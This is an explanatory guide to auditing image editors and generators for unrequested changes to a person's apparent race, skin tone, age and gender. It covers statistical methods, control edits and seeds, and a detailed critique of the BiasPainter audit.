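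In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem for pictures generated from text by asking in every prompt for an ID-style photograph with a neutral expression and a clean background. An auditor of headshot edits can't do quite the same, because the style is part of what the prompt requests. But one control edit could ask for studio lighting and a plain backdrop without mentioning work. If skin readings rise as much as they do with the headshot prompt, lighting is the likelier explanation. If they rise less, the rest of the headshot prompt's increase may come from the word "professional", or from make-up and other styling that the control edit didn't copy.

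Classifiers may also respond to styling. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, developed a way to test for this. They used a face generator to change one characteristic at a time, such as make-up, a beard or apparent age, and measured the average change in a classifier's score:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{altered face}) - f(\text{original face})\big]$$

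Their classifier detected smiles, and several of the other characteristics affected its score. The same test would show whether a gender classifier reacts to lipstick or a race classifier to straightened hair. But a generator that adds lipstick may also alter the face, which is the problem the audit is meant to detect. Photographs of the same people with and without make-up would be safer.

### What skin tone and gender labels leave out

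Skin tone is a poor substitute for race. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured the skin tone (ITA) of the faces in their dataset and found that it could not separate East Asian people from White people. Skin tone also varies widely within each group. An edit can therefore change apparent race with little change in skin tone. It can also lighten a Black woman's skin while every viewer still sees a Black woman. A race classifier would not detect that change, which matters because lighter skin carries social advantages of its own. An audit needs to measure both apparent race and skin tone and report them separately.

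Gender labels are even cruder, because FairFace offers only "male" and "female". An edit that gives a short-haired woman long hair and make-up doesn't count as a change, even if she barely recognises herself. The labels also can't describe an edit that makes an androgynous person look conventionally masculine. Wei and colleagues defend binary labels by arguing that the faces in their study don't belong to real people, so the labels describe only how a generator draws men and women. This defence is weaker for portrait editors, because the source portrait shows a real person who may not fit either label.

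Denton and colleagues chose not to alter gender in their test, partly because a binary category would reinforce narrow ideas of what men and women look like. They recommend working with visible features instead. An audit of a portrait editor could record changes in hair length, facial hair, make-up and jaw shape, which would also show the user more clearly what went wrong.

### Comparing the two pictures directly

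Some methods compare the source portrait with the output instead of labelling each one separately. Face-recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and less similar lists for photographs of different people. The similarity between the source's list and the output's list shows how much the face has changed overall. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) uses one such system, ArcFace, to analyse generated faces.

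A low face-recognition score doesn't show whether the person's race, age or just the shape of their chin changed. The score may also stay high when the person's skin is lightened or a few wrinkles disappear, because the software has to recognise people in different lighting and at different ages. Scores may not be comparable between groups. When Kärkkäinen and Joo used a face-recognition network to measure variety in several datasets, one made up mostly of White people looked surprisingly diverse. They suspected that the network was trained mainly on White faces and had become better at telling them apart. If so, the same amount of change could lower the score more for a White person than for a Black person, and the audit would underestimate the harm to Black users.

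An audit can give a judge model both pictures and a more specific instruction, such as "rate how much lighter or darker the skin is in the second picture", and the model returns a score. The model can detect that a woman's nose has become narrower without first classifying her as Latina or Middle Eastern, which avoids the false alarms that occur when a borderline face gets two different labels. Mucher and colleagues instead asked the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to put each face into one racial category, so their method has the same false alarm problem as FairFace. Comparing pairs doesn't solve the lighting problem, because skin still looks lighter in a brighter photograph.

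Before relying on a judge model, an auditor can test it on pairs with known answers. These could include two copies of the same photograph, two real photographs of one person in different lighting, and a photograph with a copy in which the auditor has lightened the skin by a set amount. The first two kinds show how often the model reports a change that isn't there, and the third shows how small a change it can detect. Seo and colleagues scored edited portraits with two judge models and also compared the scores with people's ratings.

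Human raters are slow and expensive, but apparent race is by definition what viewers see, so raters' judgments are the closest thing to a correct answer. When raters disagree about a face, its apparent race may be ambiguous. Their expectations can still distort the results. A rater who knows that the audit is about skin lightening may be more likely to report lighter skin, and one who has just seen a Black man in the source portrait may continue to see a Black man in an ambiguous output.

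Hiding the source portrait, for example by having raters label single faces in random order, prevents the second problem but brings back the errors of separate labels. For side-by-side ratings, the auditor can instead hide the prompt and the purpose of the study, crop out the clothes and background, and randomise which picture is on the left. "Which face has darker skin, or are they the same?" is a better question than "Has the skin been lightened?" If the auditor mixes in control edits and unedited pairs, raters can't assume that every pair contains a change. The same precautions make sense for judge models, because a leading question could influence their scores too.

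## Separating the prompt's effect from chance and general drift

If a headshot comes back 9 points lighter, the cause may be the prompt, general drift, the seed or measurement error. An auditor can only separate these causes by making more edits and comparing the right ones.

### The parts of a measured change

Let $\Delta_{ips}$ be the measured change when an editor applies prompt $p$ to portrait $i$ with seed $s$. It is the sum of five parts:

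$$\Delta_{ips} = D_i + P_p + I_{ip} + S_{ips} + E_{ips}$$

| Part | Meaning | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| $D_i$, general drift | What the editor does to this face under any prompt | Control edit against source portrait |
| $P_p$, prompt effect | What this prompt adds on average | Test prompt against control edit, on the same portraits |
| $I_{ip}$, interaction | What this prompt adds for this face in particular | Prompt effect in one group against another, with many portraits in each |
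| $S_{ips}$, seed variation | What the random noise adds | Many seeds for one portrait and prompt |
| $E_{ips}$, measurement error | Mistakes in the reading | Two unedited photographs of the same person |

The formula treats the prompt effect of the control edit as zero, so the other results depend on which control the auditor chooses. Innocuous edits differ a lot in how much they change a face. Nair and colleagues tracked face-recognition scores over four successive edits. With the editor Bagel, the score averaged 19% below the original for hair edits and 53% below for edits to the direction of the head or gaze. Part of that gap may arise because face-recognition software works less well on turned heads. Still, an auditor who used a hair edit as the control for a prompt that also changes the pose would wrongly attribute the effect of the pose change to the prompt's social content.

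A good control therefore requires about as much redrawing as the test prompt. For "a professional headshot", a suitable control is the studio-lighting prompt suggested earlier, with new clothes added. A second control with a much smaller edit, such as a grey wall, shows how much drift increases when the editor redraws more of the picture.

Drift also differs between people, which is why $D_i$ has a subscript. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Image edited hairstyles, hair colour and facial hair, Nair and colleagues counted 32 extra changes per 100 instructions for dark-skinned men and no more than 15 for any other group. The count includes beards and moustaches, which may raise it for men but can't explain the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned men. None of these instructions mentioned jobs or status, so if an "executive" prompt changed dark-skinned men the most, the auditor would have to subtract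 this difference in drift before attributing the result to the word.

When the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether the apparent race changed, the interaction can appear in percentage points but not in odds. Suppose a prompt multiplies everyone's odds of a change by 2.67. The rate rises from 20% to 40% in one group, and from 3% to about 8% in another whose faces the editor preserves better. The first group's increase is about four times as large in percentage points, even though the odds rose by the same factor in both groups. An audit should report both measures, because percentage points describe the harm to users and odds are closer to how the generator works.

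### How many edits it takes

One changed face in one run, as in Rona Wang's case, is compatible with a true rate of change anywhere from 2.5% to 100% (the exact 95% confidence interval). Even at 2.5%, one in 40 first attempts would show a change. Repeating the edit narrows the range slowly. Six changes in 20 runs are compatible with true rates from 12% to 54%, and no changes in 20 runs are compatible with rates up to 17%.

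Comparing two prompts takes more edits. Say 30 of 100 "professional" edits change the person's apparent race, and so do 22 of 100 control edits on other portraits. Overall, 26% of the faces changed. If both prompts really had that rate, the gap between two samples of 100 would typically be about 6 points:

$$z = \frac{0.30-0.22}{\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.74 \times \left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx 1.3$$

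The observed gap is 1.3 times the typical chance gap ($z = 1.3$). Chance alone produces a gap at least this large in either direction about one time in five, so this result is weak evidence of a prompt effect. Researchers usually look for a $z$ of at least about 2 in either direction, which chance produces about one time in 20.

With 1,000 edits of each kind and the same percentages, $z$ is 4.1, and chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. The 95% interval for the gap, which was −4 to 20 points, narrows to 4 to 12 points. An auditor would need about 470 independent edits per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

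A small audit that finds "no significant difference" may have missed a real one. With 100 edits per prompt, the data are consistent both with the word "professional" having no effect and with it changing the apparent race of an extra 20 people in every 100.

### Giving both edits to the same portraits

An auditor can compare two prompts more precisely with the same number of edits by applying both to every portrait. Some faces change under almost any prompt, perhaps because the photograph is blurred or the person's features are unusual in the training data. Using the same portraits for both prompts keeps one from appearing to cause more changes just because it was tested on more of these faces.

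Here are 100 portraits with the same totals as before, 30 changes under "professional" and 22 under the control:

| | Control edit changes race | Control edit doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **"Professional" changes race** | 20 | 10 |
| **"Professional" doesn't** | 2 | 68 |

The 20 faces that changed under both prompts and the 68 that changed under neither can't show which prompt is worse. McNemar's test uses only the other 12. If the prompts were equally likely to change a face, these 12 should split about evenly, like tosses of a coin. They split 10 to 2, which gives

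$$z = \frac{10-2}{\sqrt{10+2}} \approx 2.3$$

With numbers this small, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time, so the same 8-point gap is now moderately good evidence.

Matching helps only if the two edits tend to change the same faces. If only 8 faces had changed under both prompts, 22 would have changed under just one prompt and 14 under just the other, and $z$ would have been 1.3 again. Readers can't tell these cases apart if an audit publishes only the totals, 30% and 22%.

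### What a fixed seed hides

Many researchers fix the seed so that others can reproduce their pictures. Fixing it also means that both prompts start from the same noise, so less of the difference between their outputs comes from chance. But researchers can't measure how much results vary between seeds if they use only one. Seo and colleagues used a single seed for each editor and list tests with other seeds as future work.

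Adding portraits solves part of the problem, since the same noise affects different faces differently and some of its influence averages out. But averaging doesn't remove an effect the seed has on every picture. Some seeds tend to produce greyscale pictures, and another might tend to produce bright ones. That seed would lighten every portrait in the audit, whether there were 80 or 8,000, and the auditor would mistake this for general drift.

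Auditors can run every portrait and prompt with the same set of several seeds. This lets them compare prompts under matching seeds and see how much the results vary from seed to seed. Some commercial tools don't let the user set a seed, but repeating each request in a fresh session at least captures the total random variation.

### A thousand edits of a hundred faces

The $z$ of 4.1 was calculated as if all the edits were independent. But if an auditor makes 1,000 edits from 100 portraits, using ten seeds for each, edits of the same face will tend to agree. When a face changes easily, the tenth edit usually adds little information to the first nine.

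For $m$ edits per portrait, with a correlation of $\rho$ between edits of the same face, the effective number of edits is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 edits provide only as much information as 182 independent ones. If the control edits used a different 100 portraits, with the same correlation, $z$ would drop from 4.1 to 1.7, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Once the auditor has enough seeds to estimate their effect, new portraits therefore add more information than extra seeds.

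*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem in a different kind of audit. The researchers used an image editor to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people at work, varying apparent race and gender. They then showed vision-language models two versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which person earned more. Each photograph yields 45 pairs, so the 2,160 income comparisons come from only 48 original scenes.

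To allow for this, Chen and colleagues used a *cluster bootstrap*. For an audit of portrait editors, it works like this:

1. Draw 100 portraits at random from the 100 in the audit, putting each one back after drawing it. Some portraits will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the edits of each portrait drawn, under every prompt and seed.
3. Calculate the gap between the prompts in this new set.
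4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

If a few unusual faces produce most of the effect, the gap will vary with how often those faces are drawn, so its range will be wide. Resampling individual edits would hide this.

A *mixed model* does a similar job and estimates the parts of the change separately. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can take the form

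$$\log \frac{P(\text{change})}{1-P(\text{change})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + u_i + v_i x + w_s$$

where $x$ is 1 for the test prompt and 0 for the control. The average drift is $\beta_0$, and $\beta_1$ is the prompt effect. Each portrait has its own fragility $u_i$ and its own extra response to the prompt, $v_i$, which is the interaction. The last term, $w_s$, is whatever a seed does to every picture. A model with this many terms needs plenty of portraits and more than two or three seeds, so the bootstrap is the safer choice for a small audit.

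Photographs can also be clustered by person. In one of the photo collections that Nair and colleagues used, the older group was 41 photographs of 8 celebrities. From further edits of those photographs, we would learn more about the 8 people but very little about older faces in general.

### Why dark faces can lighten without a preference for light skin

An image editor that changed skin tone at random would tend to lighten the darkest faces. Suppose it shifts each face by up to two steps on the ten-step Monk scale, with −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 equally likely. A face in the middle gets lighter in 40% of edits and darker in 40%. A face at step 10, the darkest, also gets lighter in 40% of edits but can't get darker, so it ends up 0.6 steps lighter on average. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. Because of it, an auditor who tested only very dark-skinned people would find consistent lightening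 even if the editor had no bias toward lighter skin.

A related problem is *regression to the mean*. When an editor loses part of a face, it fills the gap with something more typical, which pulls extreme skin tones towards the middle. The table compares three invented editors on a lightness scale from 0 to 100.

| Editor | Dark face, lightness 35 | Light face, lightness 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves every face a fifth of the way towards 55 | +4 | −4 |
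| Moves every face a fifth of the way towards 70 | +7 | −1 |
| Lightens every face by 4 | +4 | +4 |

The first and third editors change the dark face in the same way, so the person pictured has the same reason to object to either. The editors differ only in how they change the light face, so the test is whether light faces darken as much as dark faces lighten. If they do, the editor is pulling all faces towards a middle skin tone. If light faces darken less, it is pulling faces towards a lighter tone. If light faces also lighten, it is lightening faces in general.

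In the audit by Seo and colleagues, skin got lighter in 72–75% of edits of Indian and Black portraits, compared with 44% for White ones. A general drift towards medium skin tones would produce a difference in that direction, but the paper does not give the share of White portraits that got darker, which is needed to judge whether drift explains the whole pattern. If that share were about 40%, the White portraits would show almost no overall shift, while if it were 5%, the editing tools would be lightening White people's skin too.

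Plotting the change against the source portrait's skin tone shows more than comparing two groups. The line crosses zero at the skin tone the editor does not change, and all other skin tones shift towards or away from it. Errors in measuring the source portrait can distort this plot. A portrait that measures as very dark may show a dark-skinned person or someone in dim light, and if the light was dim, an ordinary studio background will make the next reading lighter. Auditors can avoid this by grouping people using several photographs or their own descriptions, instead of the single reading that also serves as the baseline.

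For race and gender labels, an auditor should count switches in each direction separately, as Denton and colleagues did with their smile classifier. If 15 faces turn White and 14 stop looking White, 29 faces have changed but the number of White faces has risen by only one. The auditor should also divide each count by the number of portraits that started in that group, because in a set of 90 non-White and 10 White portraits, far more faces can turn White than the reverse.

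### When a prompt effect counts as a stereotype

A difference between a test prompt and its control shows that the wording matters, but not why. "Executive" may cause the editor to redraw more of the picture than the control does, which would produce more drift even if the editor didn't associate the word with a particular race, age or gender.

A contrasting prompt can rule out extra redrawing as the cause. For example, an editor might lighten skin by 4 points under the control edit, 6 under "executive" and 2 under "cleaner". Relative to the control, "executive" lightens skin by 2 points and "cleaner" darkens it by 2, as a stereotype about status and skin colour would predict. If both job prompts lightened skin by 6 points, extra redrawing would be the likelier cause. The comparison has to be with the control edit rather than the source portrait, because the general drift is larger than the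 effect of "cleaner" and leaves even those faces lighter than their sources.

Auditors must also make the prediction before they see the results. An auditor who tries 20 prompts on seven racial groups and measures race, age and gender has 420 comparisons. Even if no prompt had any effect, about 21 of them would pass the usual one-in-20 significance test by chance, and the auditor could easily think of a stereotype afterwards to fit almost any of those. The prediction can come from employment statistics or from pictures that the same generator makes from text alone.

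An auditor can call a prompt effect a *stereotype* when it matches the direction the auditor wrote down in advance and reverses under the contrasting prompt. This strict standard will miss some real cases. For example, a generator might associate executives with White men but have no particular association for cleaners, so only the executive prompt would change the person's apparent race or gender. The auditor could then report a prompt effect in the predicted direction, and test a second pair of occupations before calling it a stereotype.

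The two prompts should differ only in the job and ask for the same plain background and lighting. Otherwise, the difference between a bright office and a dim corridor could produce the reversal.

### Repeating an edit to magnify drift

In spring 2025, people began asking ChatGPT to copy a picture, then copy the copy, dozens of times. Know Your Meme's *Replicate This Image 100 Times* (2025) describes the trend. Language Log's *Replicate evolve the image…* reproduces the prompt "Create the exact replica of this image, don't change a thing", which one user ran 101 times on a portrait of the actor Dwayne Johnson. According to The Daily Dot, the race of the person pictured allegedly changed in most of these chains, typically from White to Black or Asian.

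The faces in the videos darkened, whereas Seo and colleagues found lightening. The difference could arise because the tools were different and a light face has more room to darken than to lighten. People are also more likely to post a chain of images if it has a startling ending. The videos still suggest a useful test, which is to ask for an exact copy. That request has no social content, so any change must come from drift or chance.

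Repetition makes drift easier to detect because random changes partly cancel. If an editor lightens skin by 2 points per edit and the seed adds a scatter of 5, ten edits in a chain produce 20 points of drift and about 16 of scatter. Ten separate edits of the source portrait would give the same ratio, with an average drift of 2 and a scatter of 1.6. When the readings are imprecise, the chain makes drift easier to detect than separate edits do. If each reading has an error of 10 points, the chain has a drift of 20 and a total uncertainty of 19, while the separate edits have an average drift of 2 and an uncertainty of 3.5.

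The five-step chains in *Exposing Blindspots* suggest that an editor doesn't change the face by the same amount each time, as this arithmetic assumes. The study repeatedly instructed five editors to make a picture represent a subject in one of six countries, such as a modern bride and groom in Korea. On a measure of visual difference, the first step changed the picture by 0.16–0.20 and the fifth by only 0.02–0.04. But the pictures also got worse in most of the editors. Experts from each country scored them for image quality and cultural accuracy, and for China, Korea, Nigeria and the United States the scores fell by 48–70% in four of the five editors. The fifth, Stable Diffusion 3.5, stayed within about 10% of its starting scores. The pictures' automatic CLIP scores hardly changed.

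These chains mix drift with the prompt's effect, because every step asked again for a particular country and sometimes a period. They covered food, buildings and wildlife as well as people. A second chain from the same pictures, with a control edit at each step, would have separated the two. Changes in the second chain would be drift, and any further change in the first would come from the prompt.

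Repeated edits also change faces when the prompts request smaller changes. *IrisMix* (2026), a paper on editing make-up, measured colour only in parts of the face that no instruction had mentioned. When FLUX.2 Klein repeatedly edited its own output, changes in skin and hair built up, and a longer prompt asking it to preserve the person's identity made little difference. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026), most methods made the person less recognisable with each edit. Batifol and colleagues found the same problem in their own editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, and two rivals, although theirs drifted more slowly.

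Images can degrade when a chain of edits runs too long. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Nano Banana Pro for an exact replica 100 times in a row, with five runs per setting. After roughly 5 to 10 steps, the pictures developed visible noise, and some took on a greenish tint. They left out realistic human faces because the distortions would be disturbing, but in a drawing of an anime character's expressions, the model began reducing the eyes' four colours to two from the second step. A tint or heavy noise would throw off a skin-tone reading or a race classifier, so about five steps is a sensible limit for an audit.

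The auditor should compare each picture with the source portrait as well as with the previous step. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes editing tools that gradually shift regions meant to stay unchanged towards the texture and style the tools tend to produce. For several of them, a score for background preservation rose from step to step while the picture moved further from the original. The auditor should also use a new seed at every step of each chain, since reusing one could add the same quirk each time.

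An auditor can strengthen the ceiling test by starting chains from both light and dark faces. If the editor pulls everyone toward a typical skin tone, the light faces will get darker and the dark faces lighter, and the auditor can see which tone they are approaching.

### A minimal protocol

A reader with access to an editor could run the following audit, which takes 2,000 edits.

1. **Write down the predictions.** For example, "executive" will lighten skin compared with the control edit, and "cleaner" will darken it. Choose the main measurement now too.
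2. **Collect 100 portraits of 100 people**, with permission to use them. Half should have light skin and half dark, with a similar mix of ages and genders in each half.
3. **Prepare four prompts.** The first changes only the background to a grey wall. The second asks for a studio portrait in new clothes against a grey wall. The third and fourth repeat the second and add "as an executive" or "as a cleaner".
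4. **Run every prompt on every portrait with the same five seeds.** Keep all the outputs, including refusals and failures, since dropping them could remove more of one group than another.
5. **Measure the changes without knowing the prompts.** Mix in pairs of unedited photographs of the same person, and have people check a sample of any software's ratings.
6. **Calculate each portrait's average change under each prompt**, then subtract. The second prompt minus the first shows the effect of extra redrawing. The executive and cleaner prompts, each minus the second, give the two prompt effects.
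7. **Find the margins of error with a cluster bootstrap** that resamples portraits. Report the results for light-skinned and dark-skinned people separately, along with the difference between them.
8. **Plot the change in skin tone against the source portrait's skin tone** for the two control edits, to check for ceilings and regression to the mean.

Tang and colleagues spent a little over $4,000 on 28,000 pictures, or about 14 cents each, so the 2,000 edits would cost just under $300 at that price. The size of effect they could detect depends on the editor. With the earlier rates of 30% and 22%, a correlation of 0.5 between edits of the same face, and a prompt effect that varies by about 10 points from person to person, the margin of error on the overall prompt effect would be about 4 points either way, small enough to detect the 8-point gap. The margin for the difference in prompt effect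 between the light-skinned and dark-skinned groups would be about 9 points, so an audit of this size could detect only a large interaction.

An audit limited to one seed can still run both prompts on every portrait and use McNemar's test, but it should report the result as applying only to that seed. If the budget allows, repeating the grey-wall edit five times on 20 of the portraits, each time starting from the previous output, would add only 100 edits and show how the person's appearance drifts as edits accumulate.

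## The BiasPainter audit of six image generators

BiasPainter, the 2024 audit by Wang and colleagues, established the practice of comparing each edited portrait with its source. It adapts *metamorphic testing*, which software engineers use when nobody can specify the correct output. They check whether an expected relationship between input and output holds. In BiasPainter, the expectation is that a neutral prompt should not change the person's apparent race, age or gender.

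The generators in the audit are now old. The main paper covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, Midjourney and InstructPix2Pix, all launched in 2022 or 2023, and a supplement adds DALL-E 2. OpenAI removed DALL-E 2 from its developer service on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations*. Nair and colleagues tested none of the six in their 2026 study of editors. The results are therefore weak evidence about current tools. An auditor could still apply the scoring method to a new tool, but the method would have the same weaknesses.

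### Portraits, prompts and settings

The source portraits were 54 photographs from VGGFace2, a public collection of faces. They cover every combination of three races (white, Black and East Asian), two genders and three age groups, with three photographs of each combination. The paper calls them "seed images", but they are unrelated to random seeds.

Wang and colleagues collected words from American employment statistics, dictionaries and word lists. Ten annotators rated each word's relevance to race, gender or age from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped words that averaged more than 3, leaving 228 prompts.

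| Topic | Number of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Professions | 62 | "a person who is a librarian" |
| Personality | 70 | "a person who is arrogant" |
| Objects | 57 | "a person with a book" |
| Activities | 39 | "a person who is knitting" |

This screening was lenient enough to keep a word that five annotators rated 5 and the other five rated 1, because its average would be exactly 3. The remaining words include "childish", "dress" and "makeup". If a prompt mentions makeup and the skin is lighter in the edited image, the editor may only have applied foundation.

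Each generator made 12,312 edits, one for each combination of the 54 portraits and 228 prompts. Wang and colleagues used three photographs per group to allow for randomness, but because they ran each edit only once, they did not measure seed variation. They also had no control edit.

The audit's settings also let the prompts strongly influence the edited images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 ran at an edit strength of 0.75, which hides most of a face under noise. InstructPix2Pix ran with a portrait scale of 1.5 and a text scale of 7.5. In the invented "executive" example, those scales preserved the woman's apparent gender only 21% of the time.

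### From one picture to a score for the generator

BiasPainter gives each edited picture three scores. For gender, a man who comes back looking like a woman counts as +1, a woman who comes back looking like a man counts as −1, and no change counts as 0. Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, supplies the gender labels and estimates each person's age. The other two scores are

$$s_{\text{age}} = \frac{\text{age}_{\text{out}}-\text{age}_{\text{in}}}{25} \qquad\qquad s_{\text{race}} = \frac{\text{grey}_{\text{out}}-\text{grey}_{\text{in}}}{20}$$

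where "grey" is the average brightness of the face, without the eyes and mouth. An age score of −1 means that the person looks 25 years younger, roughly the gap between a young and a middle-aged adult. A race score of +1 means that the face is 20 grey levels lighter. Brightness is only a stand-in for race, and the choice of 20 is somewhat arbitrary, since the white and Black source portraits differed by 30 levels on average.

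A word's score $w_j$ is the average over all $N$ pictures made with that word. The generator's score is then the average size of its $M$ word scores, ignoring their signs:

$$w_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{model score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} |w_j|$$

Ignoring the signs stops "nurse" and "pilot" from cancelling each other out. It also causes most of the trouble with the model scores.

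### Words that changed faces

For each generator and topic, Wang and colleagues list up to three words with the highest scores in each direction. This table shows six of those words across the five generators in the main paper. A dash means the word is not on that generator's list.

| Word and attribute | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SD XL | Midjourney | InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, gender | +0.89 | +1.00 | +0.89 | +0.78 | +0.67 |
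| Secretary, gender | +1.00 | +1.00 | – | +0.56 | – |
| CEO, gender | −0.56 | – | −1.00 | – | – |
| Pilot, gender | – | −0.78 | – | −1.00 | – |
| Childish, age | −1.16 | −1.19 | −1.08 | −1.00 | – |
| Taxi driver, skin | −0.50 | – | −0.47 | −1.20 | −1.62 |

"Nurse" was also on DALL-E 2's list, at +0.44, so it made men look more feminine in all six generators. If each list were three random picks from the 62 professions, the chance of any profession appearing on all six would be less than one in a million. The versions of Stable Diffusion may have learned the association from similar training data, but it would still be real and not due to chance.

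Other results also match familiar stereotypes. Prompts about cooking, knitting and sewing tended to make men look like women, while prompts about fighting, thinking, guns and supercars tended to make women look like men. "Grumpy" had the lowest possible gender score, −1.00, in both Midjourney and InstructPix2Pix. But "brave" unexpectedly scored +1.00 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, turning men into women.

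The word "childish" in the prompt made people look 25 to 30 years younger in four generators. Whether this is an unrequested change is debatable. The word usually describes an adult's behaviour, but it contains "child", so a user could reasonably expect it to affect apparent age.

The skin-tone results are the hardest to interpret. "Taxi driver" darkened faces by 9 to 32 grey levels in the four generators for which it is listed, perhaps because they drew darker-skinned drivers or put the person in a dim car. With InstructPix2Pix, "bartender" darkened faces by 44 levels, considerably more than the average difference between the white and Black source portraits. Bars are often dark, so lighting probably explains some of the change. "Doctor" was among the words that darkened faces most in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and among those that lightened them most in DALL-E 2.

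Averaged over the four topics, the published model scores were:

| Generator | Age | Skin brightness | Gender | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Midjourney | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

InstructPix2Pix scored lowest on all three attributes, as one might expect from the only one of these generators built specifically to edit pictures. Midjourney had the highest scores for skin brightness and gender, and its overall score is below those of the Stable Diffusion versions only because it changed people's ages less. The overall score treats 25 years, 20 grey levels and one change of gender as equal amounts of bias, so different units could change Midjourney's place in the ranking.

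### Why an unbiased generator still gets a positive score

Imagine a generator with no stereotypes and no drift. The scores of its pictures would still scatter around zero because of the starting noise and measurement errors. If that scatter has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a word's average over $N$ pictures has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, and is almost never exactly zero. Once the formula drops the signs, positive and negative errors no longer cancel, and the model score comes out at about

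$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \approx 0.80\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ (a scatter of 25 years for age), this floor is 0.11 for 54 pictures per word and 0.27 for nine. Adding words wouldn't lower it, because each word has its own chance error. If two generators were equally unbiased, the one whose results varied more between runs would look more biased.

Drift unrelated to the prompt also raises the score. An editor that made everyone look 10 years younger whatever the prompt would have an age score of −0.4 for every word and a model score of 0.4, the same as InstructPix2Pix's.

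The results contain signs of such drift. Wang and colleagues observe that profession words in Stable Diffusion 1.5 tend to make faces younger and skin lighter overall. For DALL-E 2, the supplement lists no profession, object or activity that darkened faces. Among object words, "book", "wine" and "cup" lightened faces most, by 66 to 84 grey levels. No obvious stereotype links cups with pale skin, and a shift that large more likely comes from a change in exposure or picture style, or from a failure to find the face.

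Some of the published model scores also can't have come from the published formula. For personality words in Stable Diffusion XL, the average size of the race scores is given as 0.96, which is larger than any score on the corresponding list. The highest scores there are 0.80, for "creative" and "kind", and the only darkening word is "sulky", at −0.33.

Wang and colleagues may have averaged the absolute values of the individual picture scores rather than those of the word scores. Changes in opposite directions would then no longer cancel within a word, which would fit the pattern. This would also raise the floor from 0.11 to 0.80 when $\sigma = 1$, about as high as the skin-brightness scores in the table. Another possible explanation is that the lists are missing some of the most extreme words.

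A better model score is possible without making any new pictures. An auditor could split the portraits at random into halves $A$ and $B$, calculate every word's score in each half, and subtract that half's average over all the words, $\bar{w}$. The score would then be

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(w_j^A-\bar{w}^A\big)\big(w_j^B-\bar{w}^B\big)$$

Subtracting the averages removes any change that all the words share. Chance errors in the two halves are unrelated, so their products average about zero. A word with a real effect tends to deviate in the same direction in both halves, which gives a positive product. The square root of a positive result is the typical size of a prompt effect in the original units.

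### Picking the most extreme words

The audit scored 228 words on three attributes for each of six generators, producing 4,104 word scores. If all of them were due to chance, about 11 would still lie more than three standard errors from zero, and those are the ones that would appear in lists of the highest scores.

The number of pictures behind each score therefore matters. Suppose again that single pictures scatter with a standard deviation of 1 and that no profession has any effect. The highest of the 62 profession scores would typically be about 0.3 with 54 pictures per word, and nearly 0.8 with nine. Several words on the lists score less than 0.3, including "traffic warden", which scored 0.26 for making people look older in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

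The lists include no margins of error, so agreement between generators is a better guide than the size of a single score. The generators clearly agree on "nurse" but disagree on skin tone for "doctor".

### A gender score that should stop at 0.5

Half of the 54 source portraits show men. If a word's edits turned all 27 men into women and left the women unchanged, its gender score would be 27 divided by 54, or 0.5, which is the highest score possible under the formula. Yet "nurse", "receptionist" and "secretary" all score 1.0 in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

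All the gender scores on the word lists are also ninths rounded to two decimal places, including 0.33, 0.44, 0.56, 0.67, 0.78 and 0.89. Scores based on 27 men would sometimes fall between ninths, such as 0.85 or 0.93. This suggests that the denominator was nine, but neither the paper nor its supplement explains why.

Each gender has nine combinations of race and age. Wang and colleagues may have used only one photograph for each combination, or taken a majority vote among its three photographs. They would then have divided the number of changes from male to female by the number of men, and the number of changes from female to male by the number of women.

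On the first reading, a score of 1.0 means that all nine men came back looking like women. That is still strong evidence of a change, and it is compatible with true rates from 66% to 100%. A score of 0.33 would mean three out of nine, compatible with true rates from 7% to 70%. If the age and skin scores also came from nine pictures per word, the higher floor of 0.27 would apply to them.

### What the 90.8% accuracy figure covers

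To check the automatic measurements, two annotators looked at pairs of source and edited pictures and agreed on what had changed. For each attribute, BiasPainter had scored 10 of the pairs as changing in one direction, 10 as changing in the other and 20 as unchanged. It matched the annotators' judgement in 109 of 120 pairs (90.8%). Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%.

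This test was easy for age and skin tone because the "changed" pairs all had scores above 1 or below −1, while the "unchanged" pairs had scores between −0.2 and 0.2. It therefore left out every age change between 5 and 25 years and every brightness change between 4 and 20 grey levels. These intermediate changes are the hardest to judge, and they include changes worth detecting, such as a headshot that makes someone look 15 years younger.

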